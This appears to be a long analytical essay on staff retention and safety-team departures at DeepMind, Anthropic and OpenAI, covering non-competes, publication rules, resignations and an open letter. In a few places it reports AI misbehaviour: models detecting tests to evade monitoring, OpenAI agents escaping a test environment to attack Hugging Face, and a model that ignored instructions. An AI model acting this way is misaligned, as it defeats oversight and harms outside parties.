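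One argument for keeping some restriction is that employers may train staff more, and share secrets with them more readily, if staff cannot go straight to a competitor. The Department for Business and Trade cites a study that linked average enforcement of non-competes to 14% more training than no enforcement. But the CMA pointed to research crediting California's ban with part of Silicon Valley's success, because people who changed jobs freely carried ideas between companies.

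### Freedom to publish as part of pay

In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), the economist Scott Stern tried to measure how much researchers value being able to publish. Comparing salaries across companies does not measure this well, because companies that allow publishing may also hire better scientists, who would earn more anywhere.

For example, suppose every employer that allows publishing pays 20% less for the same person. A strong candidate gets two offers of $80,000 with publishing and one of $100,000 without. A weaker candidate gets one offer of $48,000 with publishing and two of $60,000 without. The offers with publishing average about $69,300 and the others about $73,300. The discount looks like only 5% because the stronger candidate received more of the offers with publishing.

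Stern's solution was to study biologists finishing postdoctoral posts who had several job offers at once, and to compare the offers made to the same person. In simplified form, he estimated

log(salary offered) = a + b × (freedom to do and publish one's own research),

where a has a separate value for each scientist and so absorbs whatever employers think of that person's ability. The number b then depends only on how one person's offers differ from one another. Offers with this freedom were lower by roughly a fifth, about the discount that Schneier and Sanders quoted. The result depended on comparing offers within the same person.

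Scientists may value publishing at more than a fifth of their pay. Companies can profit from letting scientists publish, since people who take part in open science hear about useful discoveries sooner, and some of that profit may go into salaries. Stern's estimate is net of any such increase, so it may understate how much scientists value publishing. But his scientists were biologists on ordinary salaries, and someone earning £600,000 may not value publishing twelve times as much as someone earning £50,000.

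Scientists also differ widely in how much they would want in return for not publishing. *The Price of Silence*, a survey of 1,400 junior life scientists, found that some would give up publishing for nothing. Those who wanted papers mainly to get their next job asked for less compensation than those who wanted to add to scientific knowledge, and more able and better-trained scientists asked for more. If AI researchers are similar, a company that restricts publication puts off the people it most wants to keep. Safety researchers who hope that other companies will use their methods would probably also ask for more.

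### DeepMind's publication rules

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Generative AI papers that the company considered "strategic" now had to wait six months, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth releasing. One researcher, quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), could not imagine the company publishing the transformer papers today.

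DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was changing its policies so that its teams could keep contributing to the wider research community. The embargo has an obvious commercial reason, since Google published the transformer and OpenAI built ChatGPT on it. A six-month delay is also much milder than the outright ban on publishing in Stern's comparison.

Suppose a researcher would accept £400,000 with full freedom to publish or £500,000 with none. If the new rules remove half the value of that freedom, they are roughly equivalent to a £50,000 pay cut. They could also make it harder for junior staff to leave, because rivals find people partly through accepted papers, as the study of conference decisions showed. Well-known researchers lose the same freedom but stay just as visible to rivals, so the rules probably do more to drive them away.

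Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reported that DeepMind had also held back work in which Google's own models performed worse, and work that showed weaknesses in OpenAI's. Commercial secrecy explains this less well, because a paper showing that Gemini fails a test mainly helps Gemini's users, unlike a paper on how to train a better model, which helps competitors. If the report is right, these limits affect safety research at least as much as research on improving Gemini.

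### From research laboratory to "engine room"

DeepMind became famous for research with no immediate product, such as AlphaGo, which beat a world champion at the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. For *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, Nolan (2026) spoke to three current and two former employees about why so many people were leaving. They mentioned rivals' cash offers, shares in companies about to go public, low morale, and frustration with Google's place in the AI race. One former engineer said people who joined before 2023 expected a research laboratory, and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". Five interviews cannot show which of these reasons mattered most.

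The company's leaders describe the same change as a success. In August 2026 Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, handed day-to-day control to Koray Kavukcuoglu, its chief technology officer. Hassabis told staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis) that DeepMind had become "the AI engine room of Google" and that its scientific research still led the world.

Jeff Dean, who had defended Google's decision to block the Stochastic Parrots paper, left on the same day after 27 years. He and a colleague, Sanjay Ghemawat, started a company that Google has invested in, so Google has not entirely lost their work. Two months earlier Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, had left for OpenAI. Google had paid more than $2 billion in a deal to hire him and part of his start-up's team, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026). John Jumper,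 who shared a Nobel Prize with Hassabis for AlphaFold, went to Anthropic within a day of Shazeer's exit, and two AlphaFold colleagues soon followed.

By August 2026, 13 of the 29 named authors of the main AlphaFold paper had left. That looks like a collapse, but the paper came out in 2021, and over five years it amounts to a yearly exit rate of

1 − (16/29)^(1/5) ≈ 11%,

which would not be remarkable in most companies. DeepMind had also moved most of the authors to other projects in the year to July 2026, some of them related to Gemini, the Financial Times reported. Those transfers may have done more to break up the team than the departures did.

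### How fast people are leaving

The best figures on departures come from Zeki Data, a British company that tracks the careers of technical staff. Its August 2026 analysis, which Nolan reported, used public information on 20,900 researchers and advanced engineers at ten companies and left out managers, interns and non-technical staff. DeepMind's ratio of arrivals to departures fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026. In 2025 the ratio was 3 at Meta, 5.7 at OpenAI and 22 at Anthropic.

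These ratios can be turned into exit rates if one also knows how fast each company is growing. Let e be the number of people who leave in a year as a share of the staff at the start of it, and r the number of arrivals for each departure. Arrivals are then r × e, and the growth rate g is arrivals minus departures, or e × (r − 1). Hence

e = g / (r − 1).

Zeki puts yearly growth in research and engineering staff at 27% for DeepMind, 97% for OpenAI and 152% for Anthropic. The last column of the table shows departures divided by the average of staff numbers at the start and end of the year.

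| Company | Yearly growth | Arrivals per departure | Implied exit rate, opening staff | Implied exit rate, average staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 27% | 2 | 27% | 24% |
| OpenAI | 97% | 5.7 | 21% | 14% |
| Anthropic | 152% | 22 | 7% | 4% |

The choice of base matters most at the fastest-growing companies, because many of the people who could leave during the year were not there when it began. Fast growth also raises the ratio of hires to departures, even if retention is no better. If two companies each lose 10% of the staff they had at the start of the year, and one grows by 10% and the other by 150%, their ratios are 2 and 16.

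The figure of 27% for DeepMind is probably too high. It combines a ratio from a single quarter of 2026, which had not ended when Zeki collected the data, with a growth rate that appears to be an average since 2022. If DeepMind is now growing by only 12% a year, a ratio of 2 implies an exit rate of 12%. The investment firm SignalFire put DeepMind's two-year retention rate at 78% in 2025, which also implies an exit rate of 12%.

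The exit rate has still very likely risen. If it had also been 12% in 2023, with a ratio of 12, DeepMind would have had to be growing by 132% a year. However, Google merged its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain, into DeepMind in April 2023. If Zeki counted any Google Brain staff as arrivals, the early ratio is too high and has fallen less steeply since then than it appears.

Of the people who left DeepMind in the latest twelve months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Anthropic had a reputation for safety and offered shares that might soon be worth much more, so these figures do not show which of the two attracted people.

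Zeki's figures suggest that DeepMind gained specialists in large language models and related systems, although Nolan reported a net loss of this expertise because 19.2% of leavers had it, compared with 15.6% of joiners. With two arrivals for every departure, 100 leavers would take away about 19 such specialists and 200 joiners would bring about 31. The specialists would still make up a smaller share of DeepMind's staff than before, and might have less experience.

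None of this shows whether the non-competes worked. People left faster while the clauses were in force, but even more might have left without them. Some recent exits may be missing from the data, because a researcher on paid leave may still list DeepMind as her employer. A good test would compare DeepMind's staff in London with its staff in California, who don't have the clause.

### The safety staff

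Zeki's published results do not report safety work separately, and there is no public count of safety researchers who have left DeepMind, so it is unknown whether they followed the general trend. A safety team of 50 would lose six people a year at an exit rate of 12%, and 13 or 14 at 27%. A few well-publicised resignations are not enough to tell which rate is closer to the truth.

There are reasons to expect safety researchers to leave DeepMind at either a higher or a lower rate than its other researchers. Anthropic, the most common destination, is an obvious choice for people who care about safety, and the reported limits on publishing unfavourable results make safety work at DeepMind less rewarding. But DeepMind's turn towards products may have bothered safety researchers less than people who came to study proteins or games, and Gemini's greater commercial importance makes it more important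 to keep the model safe.

Google decided to move its 90-person AI responsibility team out of DeepMind and into global affairs, the division that deals with governments and legal matters. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reported fears that the team would lose access, independence and some of its ability to detect threats. In 2024 Google had moved its responsible AI teams into DeepMind. Exit rates would not include the latest move because it is an internal transfer.

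Researchers who leave may not feel free to say why. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) reported that DeepMind staff protested in November 2026 against a contract clause that bars them from criticising the company for life. They feared the clause could stop them from warning about the risks of AI. Google answered that it did not apply the clause to former employees and had already changed the contracts of new employees, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). The older contracts remained in dispute. Like OpenAI's threat to cancel equity, such a clause can discourage criticism even if the company never enforces it.

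Under Britain's Employment Rights Act 1996, no contract can stop DeepMind's staff from making a protected disclosure, which can include a warning that someone's health or safety is in danger. That covers far more than the catastrophic risks in California's SB 53. But workers normally have to make the disclosure to their employer or a regulator, and the conditions for going to a newspaper are much stricter.

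*DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) described a coming vote on a union that would negotiate for 1,200 employees in London. Its organisers, who are mainly worried about military uses of DeepMind's technology, want a right to refuse work on ethical grounds. That right would give employees who object to a project an alternative to resigning and waiting up to a year for the next job. By Hirschman's argument about exit and voice, a long non-compete may also weaken the staff's position in those negotiations, because it makes their threat to leave less credible.

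## Anthropic's retention of staff and the resignations of 2026

Anthropic was the most common destination for researchers who left Google DeepMind in the year to August 2026, and it had a reputation for keeping the people it hired. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, left OpenAI partly because he thought it was not focusing enough on safety (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI*, 2026). If a belief in safety can keep staff whom rivals want to hire, the effect should be easiest to see at Anthropic.

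### How long Anthropic's staff stay

The best-known figures come from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that follows careers through public LinkedIn profiles. For each company, it calculated what share of the people who had joined at least two years earlier were still there at the end of their second year. The last column of the table converts this to a yearly exit rate, again assuming the same fraction leaves each year.

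| Company | Still there after two years | Implied yearly exit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% |
| Meta | 64% | 20% |

Press accounts define the 80% retention figure differently. According to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, 80% of the people Anthropic hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still there two years later, which fits SignalFire's definition. Fortune (2025) applied the figure to "employees hired over the last two years", which would include people who had joined a month before. If hiring was steady, keeping 80% of that group would mean losing about 21% a year, nearly twice the rate in the table.

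The gap between Anthropic and DeepMind is too small to mean much. SignalFire does not say how many people each rate is based on, but if it followed 200 Anthropic hires, two percentage points would be four people. OpenAI's rate is clearly lower, though the period included the attempt to remove Sam Altman and the safety resignations of 2024. Meta's figure covers the whole company, because its AI staff have no separate LinkedIn page. It also counts people Meta laid off, so it is a poor guide to how many AI researchers chose to leave.

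All four rates include sales, legal and office staff, and SignalFire does not report safety teams separately. If safety researchers made up a tenth of Anthropic's hires and only 60% of them stayed for two years, the overall rate would still be 80% if 82% of everyone else stayed.

The next edition, SignalFire (2026), gives no retention rates for individual labs, so the 2025 figures have not been updated. It reports that about 9% of engineers at 12 large technology companies leave each year, less than the 11% implied for Anthropic. The comparison is rough because Anthropic's rate covers only new employees, who usually leave more often than long-serving ones. Still, 80% retention may be less exceptional than SignalFire suggests by calling it "world-class".

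SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way. For DeepMind the ratio was nearly 11 to 1. SignalFire did not say whether it had adjusted for the size of the companies. If it counted moves, and OpenAI had four times as many engineers as Anthropic, a ratio of 8 to 1 would mean that each OpenAI engineer was twice as likely to move to Anthropic as each Anthropic engineer was to move to OpenAI. A company that is hiring quickly will also attract more people from everywhere, which would raise the ratio.

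Counts of hires and losses vary even more with the method. According to SignalFire figures reported by OODA Loop, Anthropic hired 2.68 engineers for each one it lost, compared with 2.18 at OpenAI, 2.07 at Meta and 1.17 at Google. Zeki Data put Anthropic's 2025 ratio at 22. Both sources rank Anthropic first, but their ratios differ so much that neither is safe to use for calculating how many people leave.

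### Possible reasons

Anthropic attributes its retention to its mission of helping the world through the arrival of powerful AI safely. Nick Lewis, one of Anthropic's heads of recruiting, said in SignalFire's *What startups can learn from Anthropic's 80% talent retention rate* (2025) that every candidate had an interview about values, whatever the job. Anthropic was comfortable turning away even very strong candidates who did not care about the mission. This screening could raise retention simply by selecting people who were already likely to stay. SignalFire wrote the article in partnership with Lewis, so it is closer to Anthropic's account of itself than to an independent test.

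A stated mission is not enough to keep staff. OpenAI also said it existed to make sure advanced AI benefited all of humanity, but its retention rate was 13 percentage points lower than Anthropic's. A safety mission is not necessary either, because DeepMind kept almost as large a share of its staff as Anthropic, although it belongs to Google, which makes most of its money from advertising. DeepMind had other ways of keeping people, though, including its scientific reputation and non-compete clauses.

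The same article reports that 88% of candidates for technical jobs accepted Anthropic's offers, compared with 95% for sales and related jobs. This gap is only weak evidence against the safety mission being the main attraction. The mission might be expected to appeal more to researchers, but they probably also had better offers from elsewhere.

Amodei has given level pay as another reason. When Meta tried to recruit his staff in 2025, he refused to match its offers. He said that someone Mark Zuckerberg happened to pick should not earn ten times as much as an equally skilled colleague, Fortune reported. A firm rule against matching also removes the incentive to collect outside offers. But the refusal can't explain SignalFire's figures, which came out in May 2025 and describe people who had already completed two years when Meta's campaign began. Pay at Anthropic is also less level than the argument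 suggests, at least between kinds of work. In 2026, the midpoints of its advertised salaries for alignment and reinforcement learning differed by $250,000.

A more ordinary explanation is that as Anthropic's shares rose in value, staff had more to lose by leaving before their shares vested. But OpenAI's value also rose steeply in 2023 and 2024, and it lost more of its new staff than Anthropic did. Shares may still have mattered more at Anthropic if people expected a younger company to grow more.

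Anthropic has also matched employees' donations of shares. By one employee's account, the company would match up to half of an early employee's equity at three to one, and up to a quarter of a later employee's at one to one. Suppose $1 million of an early employee's shares vest in a year and she gives half of them away. Anthropic adds $1.5 million, so charities receive $2 million. At a rival that paid the same but matched nothing, they would receive $500,000. She can't donate shares until they vest, so each further year at Anthropic lets her give much more. The scheme therefore gives employees who want to donate their shares a strong financial reason to stay, even if they care little about being rich.

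Anthropic's youth probably explains more of the flows between labs than of the retention rates. SignalFire called Anthropic "the hot new startup" and described DeepMind's longer-serving staff as ready to move. The retention rates compare only new hires, which removes most of this difference in tenure. They also cover only the first two years, after which half of a typical four-year grant has yet to vest, so they don't measure what people do once they own all their shares.

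### Why mission and money are hard to separate

When a researcher stays, it shows only that she values her pay and work together more than a rival's offer. Outsiders can't tell how much she values the work itself. If she earns $2 million a year, mostly in shares, and turns down $3 million, she appears to value her work at least $1 million a year more than the rival's. But if she expects her shares to triple, she may think of her current pay as $5 million and would stay even if she disliked the work.

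Asking her might not help, because the two motives tend to go together. Someone who thinks AI will transform the world within a few years, and that Anthropic will build it better than others, has reason to think both that the work is important and that the shares will become very valuable. The donation scheme strengthens the link, since it lets higher pay fund more charitable work.

According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Anthropic abandoned a commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The policy sets out when the company will slow development or strengthen safeguards. Dropping the commitment might have made the work less attractive to safety staff, but the company's value was rising, which gave staff with equity a reason to stay. A low exit rate afterwards would therefore be hard to interpret. An individual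 departure can be more informative if the person gave up a known amount of money to leave.

### Mrinank Sharma's resignation

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, resigned in February 2026. According to Gizmodo, he had studied why AI models flatter their users, built defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism, and written one of the first AI safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. His last project was on how AI assistants might "distort our humanity".

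Sharma's letter, *Why I Left Anthropic*, was more uneasy than accusatory, and it named no decision that he opposed. He wrote that the world was in peril, and not only from AI, and that he and the organisation had both struggled to "let our values govern our actions". Anthropic thanked him for his research and told CNN that he was not its head of safety or in charge of its broader safeguards. That correction was fair, since some headlines had inflated his role, but it did not address his remark about values.

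A week later, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that Amodei had admitted Anthropic struggled to balance safety with commercial pressure. His admission makes Sharma's account of the pressure more believable, although it does not show that the pressure changed any particular safety decision.

Another safety researcher, Dylan Scandinaro, left Anthropic early in 2026 to become OpenAI's head of preparedness, as Hawley noted in *A 'World in Peril'* (2026). Jan Leike had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2024, and far more people went in that direction than the reverse.

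### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic, and his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*. Coxon had spent three years working on pretraining, rather than safety research, at OpenAI and then at Anthropic.

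He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped how much was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they thought no rival would be as careful, Nolan reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026). He also called on other researchers to rethink their work, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. According to The Next Web, he was leaving the industry altogether.

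Coxon left Anthropic after four months with no shares in the company, because its staff own none of their equity until they have worked there for six months, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). He told Axios that he had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation", which answers the common suspicion that such warnings are a form of marketing. He still held shares in OpenAI, so he was not financially disinterested, but he had criticised OpenAI as well.

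His language was stronger than his evidence about Anthropic's conduct, though he had seen the work closely. He told Axios he had not seen the company compromise on safety to keep up with competitors. His resignation was a warning about the future rather than a report of wrongdoing. He worried that people under pressure to race "have to cut corners". He also said that models now routinely detect when someone is testing them, which makes them harder to monitor.

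### Those who agreed and stayed

The replies from colleagues who had not resigned were more unusual. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct and that staff "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at more than 10% within ten years, but described the risk from current models as low. He added in a post that Anthropic was "trying its best" but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Newport quotes the post in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*.

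Hubinger's estimate is fairly close to expert opinion. Nolan cites a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers in which the typical respondent gave a 10% chance that people would lose control of advanced AI with results as bad as extinction. Hubinger's figure is more alarming, however, because it covers only the next ten years, and the survey responses had no such limit.

Samuel Marks, who leads another of the company's safety teams, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees tended to be more worried. Developers carried on, he wrote, because of commercial incentives and because they thought less responsible rivals would otherwise win. They could "nudge" AI systems towards better behaviour but could not reliably align them. The plan, in so far as there was one, was to make today's models good enough at alignment research to align their successors. A third safety researcher,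 Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*.

These researchers agreed with Coxon about the danger, but not necessarily about the company. Coxon thought Anthropic was acting irresponsibly, while Hubinger thought it was doing its best in a bad situation, a view compatible with staying.

Anthropic replied that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks. It pointed to its scaling policy and its tests for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. It also supported a "lawful, verifiable" way for companies to pace the release of powerful models together. The reply deals mainly with current models and does not answer Hubinger's point that nobody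 at the company yet knows how to align a superintelligent one. The scaling policy was also a weaker defence after the change in February.

### The case for leaving and the case for staying

Marks stays because he hopes his research will make the worst outcomes less likely. A safety researcher inside a lab can study models before their release and object to a launch while there is still time to change it. This is a good reason to stay only if managers listen and provide what the work needs. OpenAI's Superalignment team had respected leaders and a public promise of computing power but still couldn't get the chips. Hubinger and Marks were at least free to contradict their employer's reassuring tone in public, and nobody has reported that either suffered for it.

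Another argument for staying is that someone less careful would take the job. The value of staying then depends on how much better the researcher is than her replacement. Suppose she finds ten serious faults a year, while her successor would find seven and take six months to arrive. If she left, the company would miss six or seven faults that she would have found in the first year, and three in each later year. If she could prevent more harm in another job than those missed faults would cause, she should go. The argument is therefore stronger when the researcher is hard to replace because she has rare skills or unusual integrity.

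If a capabilities researcher like Coxon thinks the models are dangerous, staying means helping to build them. But his leaving slows the company only to the extent that he is more productive than his replacement, and at a company with many applicants that difference may be close to nothing. Anything his resignation achieved probably came from its effect on other people.

That effect was large but hard to interpret. Lichtenberg compared Coxon's post, which had more than 100 million views within days, with Leike's in 2024, which had 6.1 million, and Sharma's, which had about 1 million in two days. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Darren Jones, a former Treasury minister in Britain, called for an international treaty on superintelligence. Seniority does not explain the difference in views, since Leike had led the alignment work at OpenAI and Coxon had been at Anthropic for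 four months. Lichtenberg suggests that public anger about data centres had made people readier to listen, and that posts can spread because they are already spreading. A false warning can spread this way as easily as a true one, so the number of views does not show whether a warning is true.

One resignation is also weak evidence about a company of Anthropic's size. LinkedIn listed 5,567 employees in July 2026, so if one in a thousand would resign in alarm however carefully the company behaved, five or six people would do so. The agreement of senior colleagues was better evidence, because they had strong financial reasons to keep quiet.

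Critics argue that the colleagues who stayed make the company look more responsible than it is. Newport, a computer scientist, was angrier with them than with Coxon, because they described a possible catastrophe and then showed no interest in stopping work. He argues that most of the danger comes from AI agents that run for days with hacking tools and little supervision, and that companies could give these up while losing almost no revenue. If he is right, safety staff could demand that specific change instead of accepting the whole race as inevitable. He may underestimate what the companies would lose, since they want to use long-running agents to automate their own research.

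A respected safety team helps a company to recruit staff, reassure customers and argue with regulators. That is harmless if the company deserves the trust. Hubinger reduced the risk of misplaced trust by posting publicly about what the team could not yet do. But people who stay usually hold shares, which would lose value if their employer dropped out of the AI race, so they have a financial reason to find the arguments for staying convincing. Coxon's decision to leave is harder to attribute to financial interest, because he left before his shares vested.

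On balance, the case for staying is stronger for people who lead safety research and can speak openly than for those who make the models more capable. Hubinger and Coxon could both have chosen sensibly even if they agree on how great the danger is.

### The letter of July 2026

Six weeks before Coxon resigned, staff at rival companies had objected without leaving. *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter published on 28 July 2026, warned that AI companies might soon automate their own research and that progress could then outpace people's ability to understand or control the results. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier", but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

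A copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved that day, in *Pacing the Frontier*, had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, put the total at 1,324 by 2 August. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and the heads of several safety teams. Fortune (2026) also named Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind.

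The letter's signers addressed a government rather than their employers because, they wrote, each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 10% if two companies race and 2% if both slow down. If only one slows down, the other takes its customers and the risk falls only to 9%. On those numbers, an employee who persuades her own company to slow down reduces the risk by one percentage point, while an agreement that binds both companies reduces it by eight. Resigning from one company would also do little by comparison.

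An early count, reproduced by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, compared the signatures with the number of employees on LinkedIn.

| Company | Signatures | Employees | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The share of employees who signed was three times as high at Anthropic as at OpenAI, which is some evidence that Anthropic's staff are more worried about AI or more willing to say so. Amodei's signature may explain part of the difference, because it showed employees that signing was safe. The organisers may also have had more friends at Anthropic. The employee counts include sales and administrative staff, so the share among researchers was probably higher at all three companies.

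Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, which gave it weight with governments but also meant that signing it was not much of an act of dissent. In Hirschman's terms the signers used voice, but they asked nothing of their employers. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, complained that the letter was "softpedaling", and that its opening line about a "dramatically better future" disguised how dangerous many experts think the technology is. The letter probably needed milder wording to attract so many signatures. More than a thousand people from competing companies made the same request without giving up their jobs, their shares or their access to the models.

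### What a stock market listing changes

When Anthropic filed for its listing in October 2026, many of its staff were wealthy in shares but lived mainly on their salaries. After a listing, staff can sell vested shares on any trading day, usually once a waiting period of several months has passed.

A listing gives employees money they can spend, which makes those who believe in the work harder to poach but those who doubt it harder to keep. Suppose a safety researcher values a year of work she believes in as much as a 10% increase in her savings. With $300,000 in the bank, she would give up $30,000 a year to do that work. With $10 million, she would give up $1 million, so she would turn down the rival in the earlier example, who was in effect offering $950,000 a year more. But if she came to dislike the work just as strongly, the company would have to pay her an extra $1 million a year to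 stay, rather than $30,000.

A higher share price would give recent recruits a stronger financial reason to stay. The tender offer planned earlier in 2026 valued Anthropic at $350 billion, and Nolan reported in September that the listing could value it at close to $2 trillion. If the share price rose in line with this, a four-year grant worth $1.2 million at the lower value would be worth about $6.9 million. Someone who had served one year would own $1.7 million of it and lose $5.1 million by resigning. People who joined before late 2022, by contrast, would fully own a four-year first grant by the end of 2026, and would lose only unvested shares from later grants if they resigned.

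The first people free to leave are therefore likely to be the longest-serving, who probably have the most influence over how the company treats safety. The studies of stock options described at the start found that departures rose once options had vested, so the months after the waiting period ends are worth watching. New grants could delay departures, but they would attract staff less than the old ones. The company would have to be worth more than $11 trillion for shares granted at a $2 trillion valuation to grow by the same multiple as the old ones.

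Researchers' conviction also depends on who controls the company after it goes public, since they may worry that outside investors will demand faster releases. According to Fortune's October 2026 article on Anthropic's dual-class share structure, the filing gives public shareholders almost no control. A trust elects most of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold company stock. This protects the mission from investors but not from competition with OpenAI, the pressure Coxon described.

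The same article reports that the seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity. If some of that money and of the staff's matched donations goes to independent safety research, charities could offer recruits better salaries and more computing power. Anthropic's success would then give its safety researchers, including those who think the company is moving too fast, better options elsewhere.

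## OpenAI's safety organisation in 2026

Several of Anthropic's best-known safety researchers had come from OpenAI, which lost more staff in 2026. Reporters named at least eight people working in or close to safety and ethics who left that year, and OpenAI dismissed four of them. It also closed a team and put its safety staff under a research executive.

| Date | People affected | Kind of loss |
|---|---|---|
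| January | Ryan Beiermeister, safety executive | Dismissal, on grounds she disputes |
| February | Mission Alignment, a team of seven | Team closure, with a new post for its leader |
| February | Zoë Hitzig, researcher | Resignation |
| July | Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems | Departure during a reorganisation |
| July | The safety teams | Transfer to a joint research and safety division |
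| August | Chloé Bakalar, head of ethics | Resignation |
| 1 October (announced) | Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, safety staff | Dismissal |
| 3 October (announced) | David Robinson, who led the writing of launch safety reports | Resignation |

Eight exits are too few to show that safety staff were leaving unusually fast. Going by SignalFire's retention figures, OpenAI lost about 18% of its new staff each year, and at that rate a safety staff of only 100 would lose about 18 people in an ordinary year. The named exits matter more for the posts these people held and the reasons given for their leaving than for their number.

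### A closed team and a dispute over advertising

OpenAI created the Mission Alignment team in 2024 to keep its development of AGI in line with its stated mission of benefiting humanity. In February 2026 Platformer reported that the company had disbanded the team, according to Tech Brew (2026). The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, said its research was "wrapping up" and took the title of chief futurist. OpenAI had closed its Superalignment and AGI readiness teams in 2024, so Mission Alignment was the third team with a long-term remit that it closed in under two years.

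Achiam described the closure as the end of a research project that had produced its results, which is a reasonable point to stop research. But keeping a company to its mission is ongoing work, at least until the company has built AGI, so the closure makes sense only if other staff took over that work.

Hitzig resigned the same week in a New York Times essay. She had "deep reservations" about OpenAI's advertising plans and about ChatGPT's potential to manipulate users, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). A company that sells advertising can make money when its chatbot steers people towards a purchase. A safety test might not catch this, because the model would be doing what the company wanted. A better-paid post at OpenAI would not have answered Hitzig's objection, because she objected to the business plan.

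Beiermeister's case is harder to interpret. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI fired her over alleged sexual discrimination, which she denies. She had opposed a planned mode for adult conversations in ChatGPT and raised concerns about safeguards against child exploitation. Tech Brew linked the dismissal to these objections only by noting that it came soon after them, which does not show that they caused it.

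### Safety under a research executive

In July Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety. Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving, and Saachi Jain became interim head while the company looked for a permanent replacement. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, took these details from a Wired report. Heidecke had joined OpenAI in 2021 and succeeded Lilian Weng as head of safety systems in 2024. He worked on alignment and on testing OpenAI's models for dangerous abilities.

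Safety staff may have lost an independent voice in the merger. A head of safety outside the research division can take a disagreement to the top executives as an equal of the research leaders. Glaese is now responsible for research progress as well as safety, and she can settle many disagreements herself. It is unclear how much independence safety staff had before the merger, since Stan notes that OpenAI had already put safety under a research leader once in the previous two years.

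The merger also brought safety staff closer to the people who make the models. That same month, July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a confined test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A safety team that saw only finished models before launch would have been too late to prevent this. The case for working this closely with developers is stronger here than it was for the ethics teams at Microsoft and Meta, because the harm happened during testing.

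The earlier formula for the share of faults that a company fixes, f × r × a, helps to compare these two effects. Suppose the merger lets safety staff see 80% of faulty models and experiments (f) instead of 50%, and they still recognise 80% of the faults in them (r). If managers used to fix half of the recognised faults (a), the company fixed 20% of all faults. Being closer to the work could therefore make up for some loss of authority, but the company would fix fewer faults than before if managers fixed less than about 31% of those that safety staff recognise.

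Determining which effect is larger would require knowing who can delay a release or stop an experiment, and whether that person needs Glaese's agreement. A record of how often safety staff asked for a delay before and after July, and how often they got one, would be even more useful. An organisation chart is weaker evidence, because a safety leader may have a formal veto but be afraid to use it, or may persuade colleagues without having one.

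Since the merger, OpenAI has cancelled the release of a model called Astra 6.1 because it was unreliable and often ignored instructions, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026). This shows that the company could still hold back a model. But OpenAI also had a commercial reason to cancel it, since customers don't want a model that ignores their instructions, and it is unclear from the article who made the decision.

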